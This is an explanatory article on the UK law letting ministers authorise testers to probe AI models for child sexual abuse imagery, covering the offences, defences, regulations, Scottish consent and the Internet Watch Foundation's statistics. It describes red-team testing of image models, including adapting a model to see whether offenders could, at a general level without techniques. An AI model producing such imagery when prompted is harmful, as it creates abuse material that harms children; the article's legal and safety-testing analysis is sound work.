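# The UK law allowing authorised bodies to test AI models for child sexual abuse imagery

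## Why testing a model for abuse imagery was a crime

On 12 November 2025 the UK government tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies to test, without committing an offence, whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material. The amendment is now sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers explained in the UK government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability for creating and possessing such material was stopping developers from checking their own safeguards.

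Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, videos or other material depicting the sexual abuse of children, including material made by AI. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the UK charity that finds this material online and gets it removed. Internet providers, mobile networks and makers of hardware and software fund it. It runs a hotline for reports and does its own searches, and its analysts assess every report by hand. In the press release, ministers named the IWF, along with AI developers, as a body they might authorise.

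Safety testing of a generative model (software that produces text, images or video on request) largely consists of asking for things the model should refuse, recording which requests it fulfils, changing the safeguards and asking again. Producing most kinds of harmful output during a test is not a crime, but producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is, and so is keeping it as evidence of the failure.

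### The offences

Prosecutors in England and Wales use *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance on the law covering these images. Three statutes matter most to a tester.

Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it. A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by computer or otherwise, that appears to be a photograph. The CPS tells its lawyers to charge an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed. Realistic AI images meet that test. The IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains that the image need not show a real person, as long as it appears to be a photo and appears to show a child.

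Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers simple possession of the same images. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of prohibited images, which are non-photographic sexual images of children such as drawings, cartoons or obviously computer-generated pictures. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legislation on indecent photographs.

The legal problem comes from the broad meaning of "make". In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal gave the word its ordinary meaning, "to cause to exist", and held that a person who downloads an indecent photograph from the internet makes one, because a new copy now exists on their computer. Later courts extended this further. Under CPS guidance, making now includes storing an image in a computer directory, opening an email attachment and viewing a live stream. Since downloading an existing image counts as making one,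 getting a model to generate a new image plainly does too.

As the IWF also describes, *Bowden* meant that police officers who copied a suspect's hard disk were committing the same offence as the suspect. Parliament had to write a special defence for them in 2003, two decades before AI testers brought the same kind of problem to ministers.

A person commits the offence only if they make the image deliberately, knowing that it is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. The leading authority is *R v Smith; R v Jayson* (2002). Voluntarily downloading such an image to a screen is an offence, but opening an attachment with no idea what it contains is not.

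### A test, step by step

Suppose a developer in London has trained an image model but not released it. A member of its safety team prompts the model for child sexual abuse imagery to see whether it refuses.

If the model refuses, no image is made. If it complies, the tester has caused an indecent pseudo-photograph to exist, and the relevant offence is making one, under section 1 of the 1978 Act. The tester's best argument is that they didn't know this would happen, because the developer believed in its safeguards and expected a refusal. That might work once. But people test a model because they don't know whether it will refuse, and they repeat the tests because a single result reveals little about how often a safeguard fails. After the first failure, the tester knows that the next image is likely to be illegal too. The argument therefore protects only testers who stop at the first failure,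 before they can tell how often the safeguard fails.

Next, the system stores the file, perhaps automatically, in a log of outputs. Possession under section 160 requires that a person has custody or control of the image, meaning they can access it, and knows that they have it. A tester who has seen the output and knows where the log is meets both conditions. Deliberately saving another copy is also another act of making. Under *R v Porter*, a person who deletes an image and can no longer retrieve it no longer possesses it, but the CPS tells prosecutors that they can still charge making if they can prove that the file once reached the device.

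If the output looks like a drawing rather than a photograph, section 1 does not apply, but possessing the image may be an offence under section 62.

If the tester sends the file to a colleague for a second opinion, that is distribution, because under the 1978 Act a person distributes an image when they part with possession of it to someone else or offer it for someone else to acquire. Turning the screen round so the colleague can see the image would count as showing it. A colleague who opens the attachment knowing what it is likely to contain makes an image. Even a colleague who only watches the session may be at risk, because the CPS warns that passive presence while someone makes indecent images can, depending on the circumstances, amount to encouraging or assisting the offence.

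A prosecution under these provisions requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which a Crown Prosecutor can give. Prosecutors could therefore decline to charge a well-meaning tester, but a company's lawyers would not find that possibility very reassuring.

### Was testing really impossible?

Official accounts differed on how far the law prevented testing. The UK government said in the press release that developers "can't carry out safety testing". The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, went further in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, describing creating or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts". Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, was more cautious. He wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*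 (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A fortnight later, he told the Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The IWF (2025) made the mildest claim, that it was "difficult" to test AI products without committing an offence if a test inadvertently produced criminal imagery.

These are different claims, and which of them is right depends on the defences that already existed.

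The most promising defence was the one Parliament wrote after *Bowden*. Under section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, *Criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, a person charged with making an image is not guilty if they prove that making it was necessary for the prevention, detection or investigation of crime. The wording does not limit this defence to the police. A developer could argue that it made the image to prevent crimes by future users of its model, which fits the statute reasonably well.

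To use the defence, a developer would have to prove that making the images was "necessary", and a prosecutor could ask why the indirect checks other companies were using would not have been enough. The CPS's *Memorandum of Understanding*, an agreement with the National Police Chiefs' Council on how to apply section 46, is aimed at people who come across existing images and need to copy them to report them. The CPS looks for a prompt report to the authorities, as few copies as possible and an identified professional duty. It also warns that people who seek out this material with no legitimate duty to do so are liable to prosecution. A tester who deliberately creates new images, with no offender to report, fits poorly with almost all of this guidance.

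The same memorandum describes a form of permission that the blunter official statements omit. Officers acting for a chief officer or the National Crime Agency can give an organisation written authority to do particular work, and there will be no criminal investigation if it keeps to the conditions. One of the permitted purposes is preventing another person from committing an offence in connection with indecent images. The CPS gives the IWF as an example of a body that might hold this authority. In principle, the IWF or even a developer could therefore have asked for permission to test a model. It is unclear whether the police would have granted it, and a promise not to investigate gives less protection than a legal defence.

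"Legitimate reason" is a separate defence and in some ways a broader one. It applies to possessing and distributing an image, but not to making one. The courts treat it as a question of fact in each case; in *Atkins v DPP*, one of the leading cases, the defendant claimed to be doing research. A safety team might therefore have had a decent defence for storing an image and sharing it with colleagues, but a much weaker one for generating it.

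The remaining defences are narrow. Since October 2023, staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and anyone it engages or who assists it, have had a defence when they make an image for Ofcom's online safety functions. This does not cover a company testing its own product for its own reasons. Members of the Security Service and of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, have a defence for images they need to make in the course of their functions, but it does not extend to developers or charities.

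The IWF was in a stronger legal position than any company. Under the memorandum, it may keep images for up to two years to train industry staff and build tools that recognise abuse imagery, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's phrase "in all contexts". But that permission is for existing images and contains nothing about creating new ones.

The word "can't" therefore overstates the law. A developer had an arguable defence to making the imagery, a better one to possessing it, and a possible route to written permission. But it had no assurance in advance, and the stigma of the offence alone would deter most employees from volunteering. Hanson's second phrase, "significant legal risk", best describes a developer's position, while the IWF's "difficult" fairly describes its own. The Home Office repeated Hanson's wording in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated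 Powers Memorandum*, its fullest account of why it wanted the power, and cited no prosecution of a tester in either document.

### A new offence for the models themselves

The bill through which ministers planned to protect testers would also expose some of them to a further charge. In February 2025, after a campaign by the IWF, the Home Secretary announced a ban on AI models optimised to produce abuse imagery (IWF, 2025). At the time, only the images themselves were illegal.

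Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. Parallel sections cover Northern Ireland and Scotland. This image-generator offence carries a maximum sentence of five years' imprisonment. If a company commits it, a director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

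An ordinary developer testing its own unaltered model, as in the example above, should be safe from this offence. A general-purpose model that turns out to be capable of producing CSAM is not "made or adapted" for that use. In its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (May 2026), the UK government promised that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

Other testers might commit an offence under section 72, because anyone who wants to study the models that offenders actually use has to possess one. A developer may also find that the direct way to learn whether a stranger could adapt its model to produce abuse imagery is to adapt the model itself, which section 72 also forbids. The offence has its own crime-prevention defence, which is slightly wider than the older one. The defendant need prove only that they acted for the purpose of preventing, detecting or investigating crime,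 not that the act was necessary. The Home Office seems not to have relied on this defence to protect testers outside law enforcement. In its June 2025 memorandum to the UK Parliament, it described the defence as covering law enforcement agencies and explained that the bill already included a separate power to authorise tests of image-generators. The November amendment replaced that power with a broader one.

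Section 72 did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent, and the official text still marked it as prospective on 25 August 2026. Until ministers appoint a start date, it is a future risk that testers have to plan for.

### What companies did instead

Without direct tests, most companies relied on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". AISI does not list them, but the law allowed checks that do not produce an image. A developer can compare its training data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, such as those the IWF compiles. It can check that a filter blocks forbidden requests before they reach the model. It can also infer how the model would handle unlawful requests from how it handles lawful ones.

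None of these shows what the model will do when a determined user gets past the filter. Fingerprints catch only images that somebody has already found and catalogued. A model's good behaviour on lawful requests is weak evidence of how it will respond to unlawful ones. In a joint safety protocol, AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn list the reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs among the unsolved technical problems. The UK government said in its memorandum on the amendment that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or verify that a change had worked.

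## How the testing defence works

Before ministers tabled the November amendment, the bill already let the Secretary of State make regulations authorising tests. In the version that the House of Commons sent to the Lords in June 2025, this power was in subsections (5) to (8) of clause 63, which also created the image-generator offence. According to the UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025), the power covered tests of image-generators only.

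That would not have much helped the London developer in the earlier example, which wants to know whether a user could get abuse images out of its ordinary model. The power also covered too few offences. The Home Office's June 2025 memorandum to the UK Parliament lists four: publishing an obscene article, taking or making an indecent photograph of a child, sending an indecent message over a public network, and the image-generator offence itself. Regulations could have authorised a tester to retain information, but the list left out simple possession under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, so a tester might have had permission to make an image but no protection for keeping it.

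In a letter of 12 November 2025, the day he tabled the new clauses, Lord Hanson explained that they replaced subsections (5) to (8). He presented the change mainly as an extension to other harms. Ministers would be able to authorise tests for abuse advice (such as guidance on grooming techniques), extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, as well as for CSAM. The new wording also covers testing whether any technology could be used to create illegal material, whatever its maker intended. This change is less conspicuous but probably matters more to AI developers.

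The Lords debated the clauses on 27 November 2025. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the clauses, by then sections 111 and 112, came into force on 29 June.

### What section 111 allows

Subsection (1) allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that "provide defences to relevant offences" for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to carry out testing. Ministers must therefore make regulations creating the technology testing defence, and then authorise the particular tester, before that tester is protected from conviction. The word "may" leaves both steps to their discretion, and nothing in the section obliges a developer to test.

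Under the draft affirmative procedure, both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations before it becomes law. The Secretary of State can then authorise individual testers without parliamentary approval. The Home Office explained in the UK government's memorandum on the amendment that the Secretary of State could also authorise someone inside a government department, so AISI could presumably become an authorised tester.

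Clause 63 had instead required regulations to name each outside tester, but under the negative procedure, in which regulations take effect unless either House votes them down. Parliament now has more control over the general rules but less over which testers they cover.

Subsection (2) defines "technology testing activities" as activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing technology for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create, or help create, prohibited material, which suits an investigator examining a model taken from offenders. The other is to test whether the technology may be used to create, or help create, such material, which suits a developer checking its own product.

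The section does not define "technology" or limit it to AI. It also does not limit testing to unreleased products, so an authorised tester could examine a model that has been on the market for years. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, however, described the plan as one for assessing models before release.

Subsection (3) defines "prohibited material" as anything in relation to which a person could commit a relevant offence, which covers much more than images. Possessing a manual on abusing children is a relevant offence, so testers could check whether a chatbot will write one. A generator of child sexual abuse images is also prohibited material, so testers could check whether a coding model would help somebody build one.

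Under subsection (4), the regulations may attach conditions to authorisations, either by setting them out directly or by letting the Secretary of State decide them case by case. They may also allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may provide for enforcement when a tester breaches a condition, including through new criminal offences punishable only by a fine. The regulations may also provide for fees to recover the government's costs, which the Home Office expects to come from processing authorisations and monitoring compliance. Section 111 does not exempt charities from fees, though the regulations could.

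### The list of offences

Section 112 lists the relevant offences. It has twelve entries for England and Wales, compared with four in clause 63, and separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Subject | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Protection of Children Act 1978, s. 1(1)(a)–(c); Criminal Justice Act 1988, s. 160(1) | Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, ss. 52(1)(a)–(c) and 52A | Protection of Children Order 1978, art. 3(1)(a)–(c); Criminal Justice (Evidence, Etc.) Order 1988, art. 15(1) |
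| Prohibited images of children | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, s. 62 | No separate entry | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, s. 62 |
| Image-generators | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s. 46A | Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, s. 52D | Sexual Offences Order 2008, art. 42A |
| Advice on abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015, s. 69 | Sexual Offences (Scotland) Act 2009, s. 41A | Serious Crime Act 2015, s. 69 |
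| Extreme pornography, including images of strangulation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, ss. 63 and 67A | Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, ss. 51A and 51D | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, ss. 63 and 67A |
| Intimate images | Sexual Offences Act 2003, ss. 66B(1), 66E(1) and 66F(1)–(2) | Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016, s. 2 | No entry |
| Obscene or indecent publications and messages | Obscene Publications Act 1959, s. 2; Communications Act 2003, s. 127(1) | Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, s. 51 | Common-law offence of publishing an indecent or obscene article |

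For CSAM, the list covers every stage of the London developer's test. It also covers the whole image-generator offence, including making or adapting a generator. The defence could therefore protect a tester who alters a model to see how easily an offender could do the same. The Home Office's May 2026 factsheet on the Act mentions only permission to possess image-generators, but section 112 is worded more broadly.

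The coverage of intimate images is less consistent across the UK. The England and Wales list includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult, asking someone else to create one, and sharing real ones. The only such offence on the Scottish list is disclosing, or threatening to disclose, an intimate image. Northern Ireland's list has no intimate-image offence, although Hanson's letter described the provisions as UK-wide.

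### Some hard cases

Section 111 does not protect a university researcher who tests a public model for CSAM without authorisation from the Secretary of State, even if the researcher has good motives and uses careful methods. The researcher would have to rely on the older and less certain defences for crime prevention and legitimate reasons. It is also unclear whom an authorisation would cover within an organisation. A company is a "person" in law, so the Secretary of State could authorise the company, but an employee would make the image. The regulations will need to establish whether an authorisation protects staff, outside contractors and the psychologist who sits in on a session.

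The regulations could make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised company to break a condition, such as a limit on how long it may keep images. Section 111 leaves open whether the company would also lose its defence and face prosecution for possessing the images, an offence that can carry a prison sentence for an individual. Under Clause 63, the company would have lost the defence, because the clause protected only conduct that complied with the conditions. The Home Office memorandum seems to favour the fine, which it describes as a possible sanction for "authorised, but non-compliant, testers". But the regulations could fine testers for minor lapses and remove the defence for serious ones.

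The same problem is more awkward if ministers suspend a company's authorisation. Images from earlier testing would still be on its servers. Unless the regulations give it time to hand over or destroy them, the company would possess illegal images without the technology testing defence.

The phrase "in connection with" will matter most after a test has found a weakness. It clearly covers storing the outputs, having a colleague review them and retesting after a fix. It less clearly covers using the outputs to train a filter that blocks similar images. A company could argue that there is little point in finding a weakness it is not allowed to fix, and Hanson told the Lords that the defence could help companies "design out harmful outputs" (Hansard). However, both purposes in section 111 are about finding out what a technology can do, and training a filter changes the technology. A company that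 generated images mainly to build a training set would have a weak case, because testing would no longer be the reason for making them.

Finally, a tester may commit an offence that is not on the list, such as one of two created by the same Act. Section 106 covers possessing or publishing pornographic images of sex between relatives. Section 107 covers pornographic images in which at least one person is, or is pretending to be, under 16. Both apply to images of people whom a reasonable viewer would think real, so a convincing AI image might qualify. An authorised tester looking for CSAM could end up with a picture of an apparent adult pretending to be 15 and have no technology testing defence to a section 107 charge.

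This gap is fairly small. Neither section was in force in late August 2026, both allow a defence of legitimate reason for possession and publication, and many such images would also fall under offences that are on the list. The Secretary of State can also add offences to section 112 by regulations, again with the approval of both Houses. The Home Office justified that power partly as a remedy if Westminster "inadvertently fails" to update the list. It is not clear whether Westminster left out sections 106 and 107 by accident.

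### Why ministers left the detail to regulations

The UK government gave several reasons for including so little detail in the Act. The organisations that need to test will change over time, and slow approval could leave periods when nobody can test a new kind of image generator. The conditions are likely to be technical, and rules that suit today's models may not suit later ones because AI is changing quickly. The Home Office also wanted time to decide how to manage the risk of authorised testers ignoring safety conditions, and said it was still exploring alternatives to a criminal penalty.

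These are good reasons for keeping the names of testers and the technical conditions out of an Act of Parliament, but they are less convincing for some basic legal questions. How image models work has no bearing on whether a breach forfeits the defence or on who bears the burden of proof. Section 111 does not mention the burden of proof, whereas the older defences generally require the accused to prove that they apply. A developer deciding whether to let its staff run these tests would want to know if the new defence will require this too.

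Section 111 does not require ministers to publish the conditions they set for individual testers, or even to name the testers. The Home Office called authorisation "essentially a contractual or regulatory process", a phrase it had also used in June to justify light scrutiny of the original power. Some secrecy would be sensible, since details of a test could help offenders. But if ministers put most of the conditions in individual authorisations, Parliament could approve the regulations without seeing the rules that matter most in practice.

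### Scotland's questions about consent

Most criminal law in Scotland is the responsibility of the Scottish Parliament, which could have created its own testing defence. Its Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee examined the new clauses in January and February 2026 and published its report, *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), on 17 February. Under sections 111 and 112, the Secretary of State must consult the Scottish Ministers before making regulations on devolved matters, but does not need their agreement. The same applies to Northern Ireland's Department of Justice.

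The committee asked both governments why the power should belong to the Secretary of State rather than the Scottish Ministers. It also asked whether they had considered sharing the power, or requiring Scottish consent before the Secretary of State used it.

The Scottish Government was content with the arrangement. It replied that a single UK-wide structure would be consistent and flexible, and that a separate Scottish power might delay the approval of organisations based in Scotland. The UK government argued that separate powers could lead to different criteria, safeguards and enforcement across the UK, leaving testers unsure of the law. It rejected a consent requirement because the defence "must remain operationally responsive".

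The argument for uniformity is reasonable, since a company with staff in both Edinburgh and London would not want two sets of rules for one test. But the committee pointed out that the two governments could achieve uniformity by passing matching legislation at the same time, as they do in many other areas. The argument about speed is weaker, because the committee had asked about consent to the regulations, which already have to wait for approval by both Houses at Westminster. The quick decisions are the individual authorisations, and ministers could have exempted those from any consent requirement.

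The committee also noticed that neither government's answer on consent mentioned the Scottish Parliament's role. Ministers will lay the regulations only at Westminster, and members of the Scottish Parliament will have no formal procedure for examining them. The Scottish Government promised to write to the relevant committee whenever the Secretary of State uses the powers. The Scottish Parliament's committee accepted the affirmative procedure and, in principle, the delegation. It left the Criminal Justice Committee, which was leading on the bill, to decide whether the powers were appropriately framed.

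### The safeguards

Hanson promised the Lords "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". The Home Office and AISI are to design these in consultation with experts from industry, child-safety organisations, law enforcement and universities. AISI expects ministers to authorise only a "small number" of organisations. It says the safeguards should stop sensitive content from leaking, set clear limits on what testers may do, and protect researchers' wellbeing.

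A successful test leaves behind illegal images and a record of how the tester obtained them. If these leaked, the record could be as useful to an offender as the images. Each laboratory holding such a collection would be a new target for thieves. But testing is only useful if the developer keeps enough evidence to understand a failure and to check later that the repair worked.

Limits on testing involve a similar trade-off. Each extra attempt gives the developer a better estimate of how often its safeguards fail, but may also produce another abuse image, possibly one that resembles a real child. Testers' welfare is also a concern, because someone will probably have to look at some of the results. IWF analysts do this work professionally, but a software engineer on a safety team may never have seen such an image.

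AISI's account gives these aims but no retention period, cap on the number of images or minimum level of support for staff. It also does not identify who would inspect the testers.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made regulations under section 111, opened a public consultation on them or announced an authorised tester.

The technology testing defence is not available to anyone until regulations exist. Even if the Secretary of State approved a developer's plans in writing now, the developer would not have a defence under section 111. A developer who produces CSAM in a test today is in much the same legal position as before the amendment, with the same uncertain defences.

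Before ministers can give the first authorisations that carry any legal protection, they have to settle the safeguards, consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on devolved matters, lay draft regulations and win a vote in each House. The Act sets no deadline for these steps. The Act also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content, and for that power section 249 does require them to report their progress to the UK Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless they have already laid draft regulations.

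If ministers bring the image-generator offence into force before the testing regulations, anyone outside government who studies the models that offenders use will have to rely on that offence's own crime-prevention defence.

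## What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures show

When ministers announced the amendment, they supported it with new IWF figures. Their headline figure was that reports of AI-generated CSAM had more than doubled in a year. In the same data, the number of AI images and videos the IWF found had fallen by 14%. Both figures are correct because the first is a count of reports and the second is a count of individual images and videos.

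### How the IWF counts

The IWF almost always uses "report" to mean one webpage. If an analyst confirms that the page holds criminal material, the IWF "actions" the report by taking steps to get the material removed. A single confirmed image is enough for this. According to the IWF's *Types of Reports*, one URL may hold thousands of images but still counts as one report.

The IWF counts images and videos separately, file by file. Its assessors grade each one by the most severe activity it shows. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers other indecent images. The assessors' software then creates a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file), so nobody has to view an identical copy again.

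The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* sets out conventions that affect the totals. A grid of many small pictures counts as one image. A video counts as one item whether it lasts a few seconds or more than an hour. Changing a single pixel produces a new hash, so two pictures that look the same can count as two images. To limit what assessors have to watch, the IWF records only a video's severity, not the age or sex of the children in it. Its statistics on age and sex therefore describe still images.

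### The November 2025 figures

The figures that the UK government published with the amendment compare January to October 2024 with the same months of 2025.

| January to October | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports acted on | 199 | 426 | +114% |
| Images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 | −14% |
| Category A items | 2,621 | 3,086 | +18% |
| Category A share of all items | 41% | 56% | +15 points |
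| Images of children aged 0 to 2 | 5 | 92 | +87 images |
| Girls' share of illegal AI images | not given | 94% | |

The number of reports rose by a factor of 2.1 while the number of items fell, so the average report went from about 32 items to 13. "More than doubled" means that IWF analysts confirmed AI-generated abuse imagery on more than twice as many webpages as a year earlier. The increase doesn't show that analysts found, or that offenders made, twice as much imagery.

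Some coverage mistook the 426 reports for 426 pieces of material. This understates the amount of material the IWF found by a factor of 13 and makes it appear to have doubled, when it fell modestly.

There are several possible reasons why the number of pages rose while the number of items fell. Offenders may have spread their material over more sites, with less on each. They may have posted copies of the same files on more pages, which would add reports without adding many new files to assess. Or the 2024 total may have included a few very large galleries with no equivalent in 2025. The averages don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because wider distribution would mean that more people could come across the material, whereas the absence of one or two large galleries would have little significance.

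The share of Category A material rose from 41% to 56%, which the IWF took as a sign that criminals were using AI to make the most extreme imagery. But most of the increase came from a fall in the number of less severe items the IWF found, from 3,838 to 2,474. That fall alone would have raised the Category A share to about 51%. The number of Category A items rose by 465, which alone would have raised the share to about 45%.

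The number of images of the youngest children rose eighteenfold, from 5 to 92. This is the most upsetting figure in the release, but it is statistically the weakest. The 92 images are less than 2% of the items found in those ten months, and the IWF has observed creators generating large sets of images of the same child, so a few such sets could account for the whole increase. The finding that girls made up 94% of the images is much more solid, but it isn't new. The proportion was 98% in the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, which covers 2024.

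### The rest of 2025

In March 2026, the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) put the number of realistic AI images and videos found in the whole of 2025 at 8,029, a 14% increase on 2024. The previous November, the count had been down by 14%.

| Full year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 |
| Realistic images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 |
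| of which videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| of which still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 |
| Prohibited (non-photographic) items | 581 | 82 |

The reversal is partly due to a difference in what was counted. The November figures seem to have included prohibited images, because they gave 199 reports for the first ten months of 2024, more than the 193 reports of realistic images for that whole year. The March comparison left prohibited images out. With them included, the total rose from 7,644 to 8,111, or about 6%.

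Timing is the other part of the explanation. The IWF had counted 5,560 items by the end of October 2025, so it must have counted about 2,500 more in November and December, nearly a third of the year's total. A count that can change direction in two months is a poor guide to a small annual trend. The growth in reports was more consistent. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a full-year increase of 154% in reports with realistic imagery, so the number of affected pages more than doubled on either measure.

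The material added in November and December 2025 also reversed most of the apparent rise in severity. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) classes 2,233 of the year's AI videos as Category A, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the Category A share of still images at 23%, or roughly 1,050 images. Together they come to about 3,300 items, or 41% of the total, the same share as in January to October 2024. On these figures, the last two months of 2025 added a large amount of material but only about 200 Category A items.

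The most severe material shifted from still images to videos. In 2024 nearly all the AI material the IWF found was still images, and about four in ten items were Category A. In 2025 the proportion was much lower among AI stills, but 65% of AI videos were Category A, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. AI stills were also more severe than other stills, 15% of which were Category A. So the IWF has good evidence that the AI material it finds is more extreme than the rest, but weaker evidence that AI material as a whole became more extreme during 2025.

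### The 26,385% rise in videos

The most quoted statistic from the full-year data is a 26,385% increase in AI videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. The percentage is correct, but it is almost meaningless as a measure of scale because the starting number is so small. Finding another 13 videos in 2024 would have cut the increase to about 13,100% without changing anyone's understanding of the problem. The IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026), published in January, gives 3,440 videos and an increase of 26,362%, so a difference of three videos changed the figure by 23 percentage points.

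Videos went from almost none of the AI material the IWF found to 43% of it in a single year. The IWF suggests that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed, and that people who had been making still images may have moved to video. It does not record such switching, but its analysts say they have seen it. Still images fell by about 35%, which is consistent with that explanation.

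Totals are also hard to compare because a video counts as one item, just as a picture does, although it may contain thousands of frames and take much longer to watch. Replacing 2,500 pictures with 2,500 videos would leave the total the same, even though most people would consider that a change.

### From what analysts find to what exists

All these figures count what the IWF came across. The IWF acknowledges that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. Seventeen analysts search for material and respond to public reports. The count will rise if they spend more time on sites known for AI imagery, even if nothing has changed online, and will fall if a site moves somewhere they cannot reach.

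The figures do not include material that an offender makes and keeps on a home computer. The IWF published a snapshot study of AI imagery on a dark web forum in 2023 and updated it in 2024, but it left that imagery out of its annual counts of URLs.

The figures also include only images that analysts recognise as AI-generated. In its account of 2024, the IWF said that analysts recorded imagery as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it, and that the true number could be higher. Recognising AI images has probably become harder since. Analysts used to mention an overly polished look as a clue, but the IWF reports that this no longer worked in 2025 because many AI images were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, writes in the foreword to its 2026 study that experts can often identify some images as synthetic only because they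 know the victim and know that the event never happened.

An AI image that isn't recognised as one is still removed, because UK law treats realistic AI images like photographs. But it is left out of the AI count. This undercount probably grows as the models improve, so the AI count could level off while the amount of AI material keeps rising.

Identified AI imagery is a small part of what the IWF handles, even allowing for a large undercount. In 2025 the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports as criminal, of which 491, about one in 635, contained realistic AI imagery. Among still images, the proportion was about 1% (4,586 of 449,298). The IWF acknowledges that the share is small and says its concern is based on the speed of growth, the severity of the material and the harm to real children whose likenesses appear in it. The counts don't show how many real children are affected, because the same child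 may appear in many images and some images depict children who do not exist.

A developer also can't learn much about its own model from these figures, because they record what people posted online and don't measure how often a particular model's safeguards fail.

### The first half of 2026

The IWF's next figures appeared in autumn 2026, and most of the press coverage came around 5 October. Between January and June that year, analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025.

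The headline of the IWF's release compares one count of images with another, and Pandey (2026) pointed out in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the figures cover still images only. However, bdnews24 reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) that the "volume" of AI-generated abuse material had already passed the total for 2025. That total was 8,029 including videos, so the claim is true only if the IWF found more than about 1,700 AI videos in the first half of 2026. It found them at almost exactly that rate in 2025, so the claim may well be correct, but a count of still images isn't enough to confirm it.

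The 2025 baseline also differs slightly from the 4,586 still images in the IWF's annual data. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the increase is 38% when calculated from that figure.

The choice of comparison year matters more, because the IWF found unusually few AI stills in 2025, when video was taking over. It had found about 7,050 in 2024, and the first half of 2026 had not yet passed that total, though the full year would comfortably exceed it at the same pace. The figures therefore show a strong recovery in still images after a dip. They are good evidence that video did not replace still images for long, but weaker evidence of the unbroken surge that "more in six months than in all of last year" suggests.

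The same coverage included figures from Report Remove, a service through which children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked online. "Report" has a different meaning here, because each one comes from a child. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, so the reports cannot be added to the AI totals. But the reports do not depend on where the IWF's analysts choose to search, and they are also rising.

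## Reactions and the dispute over compulsory testing

Both charities in the BBC's coverage of the announcement welcomed the amendment, but one objected that developers would be free to ignore it. Peers took up the same objection in the House of Lords.

Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, told the BBC that the change would mean child safety was designed into AI systems, "not bolted on as an afterthought". Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, went further, promising that legitimate AI tools "cannot be manipulated into creating vile material". Testing cannot guarantee this, because a test may find one weakness but can't prove that there are no others, and somebody still has to fix the one it found. Kerry Smith of the IWF was more careful, saying the announcement "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release.

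Rani Govender, who works on online child safety policy at the children's charity NSPCC, said that "this cannot be optional" and asked for a mandatory duty on AI developers to use the provision. The Internet Watch Foundation had also wanted obligations, and in March 2025 it was pressing for "robust" safety-by-design rules in a future AI bill, according to its *AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool* (2025).

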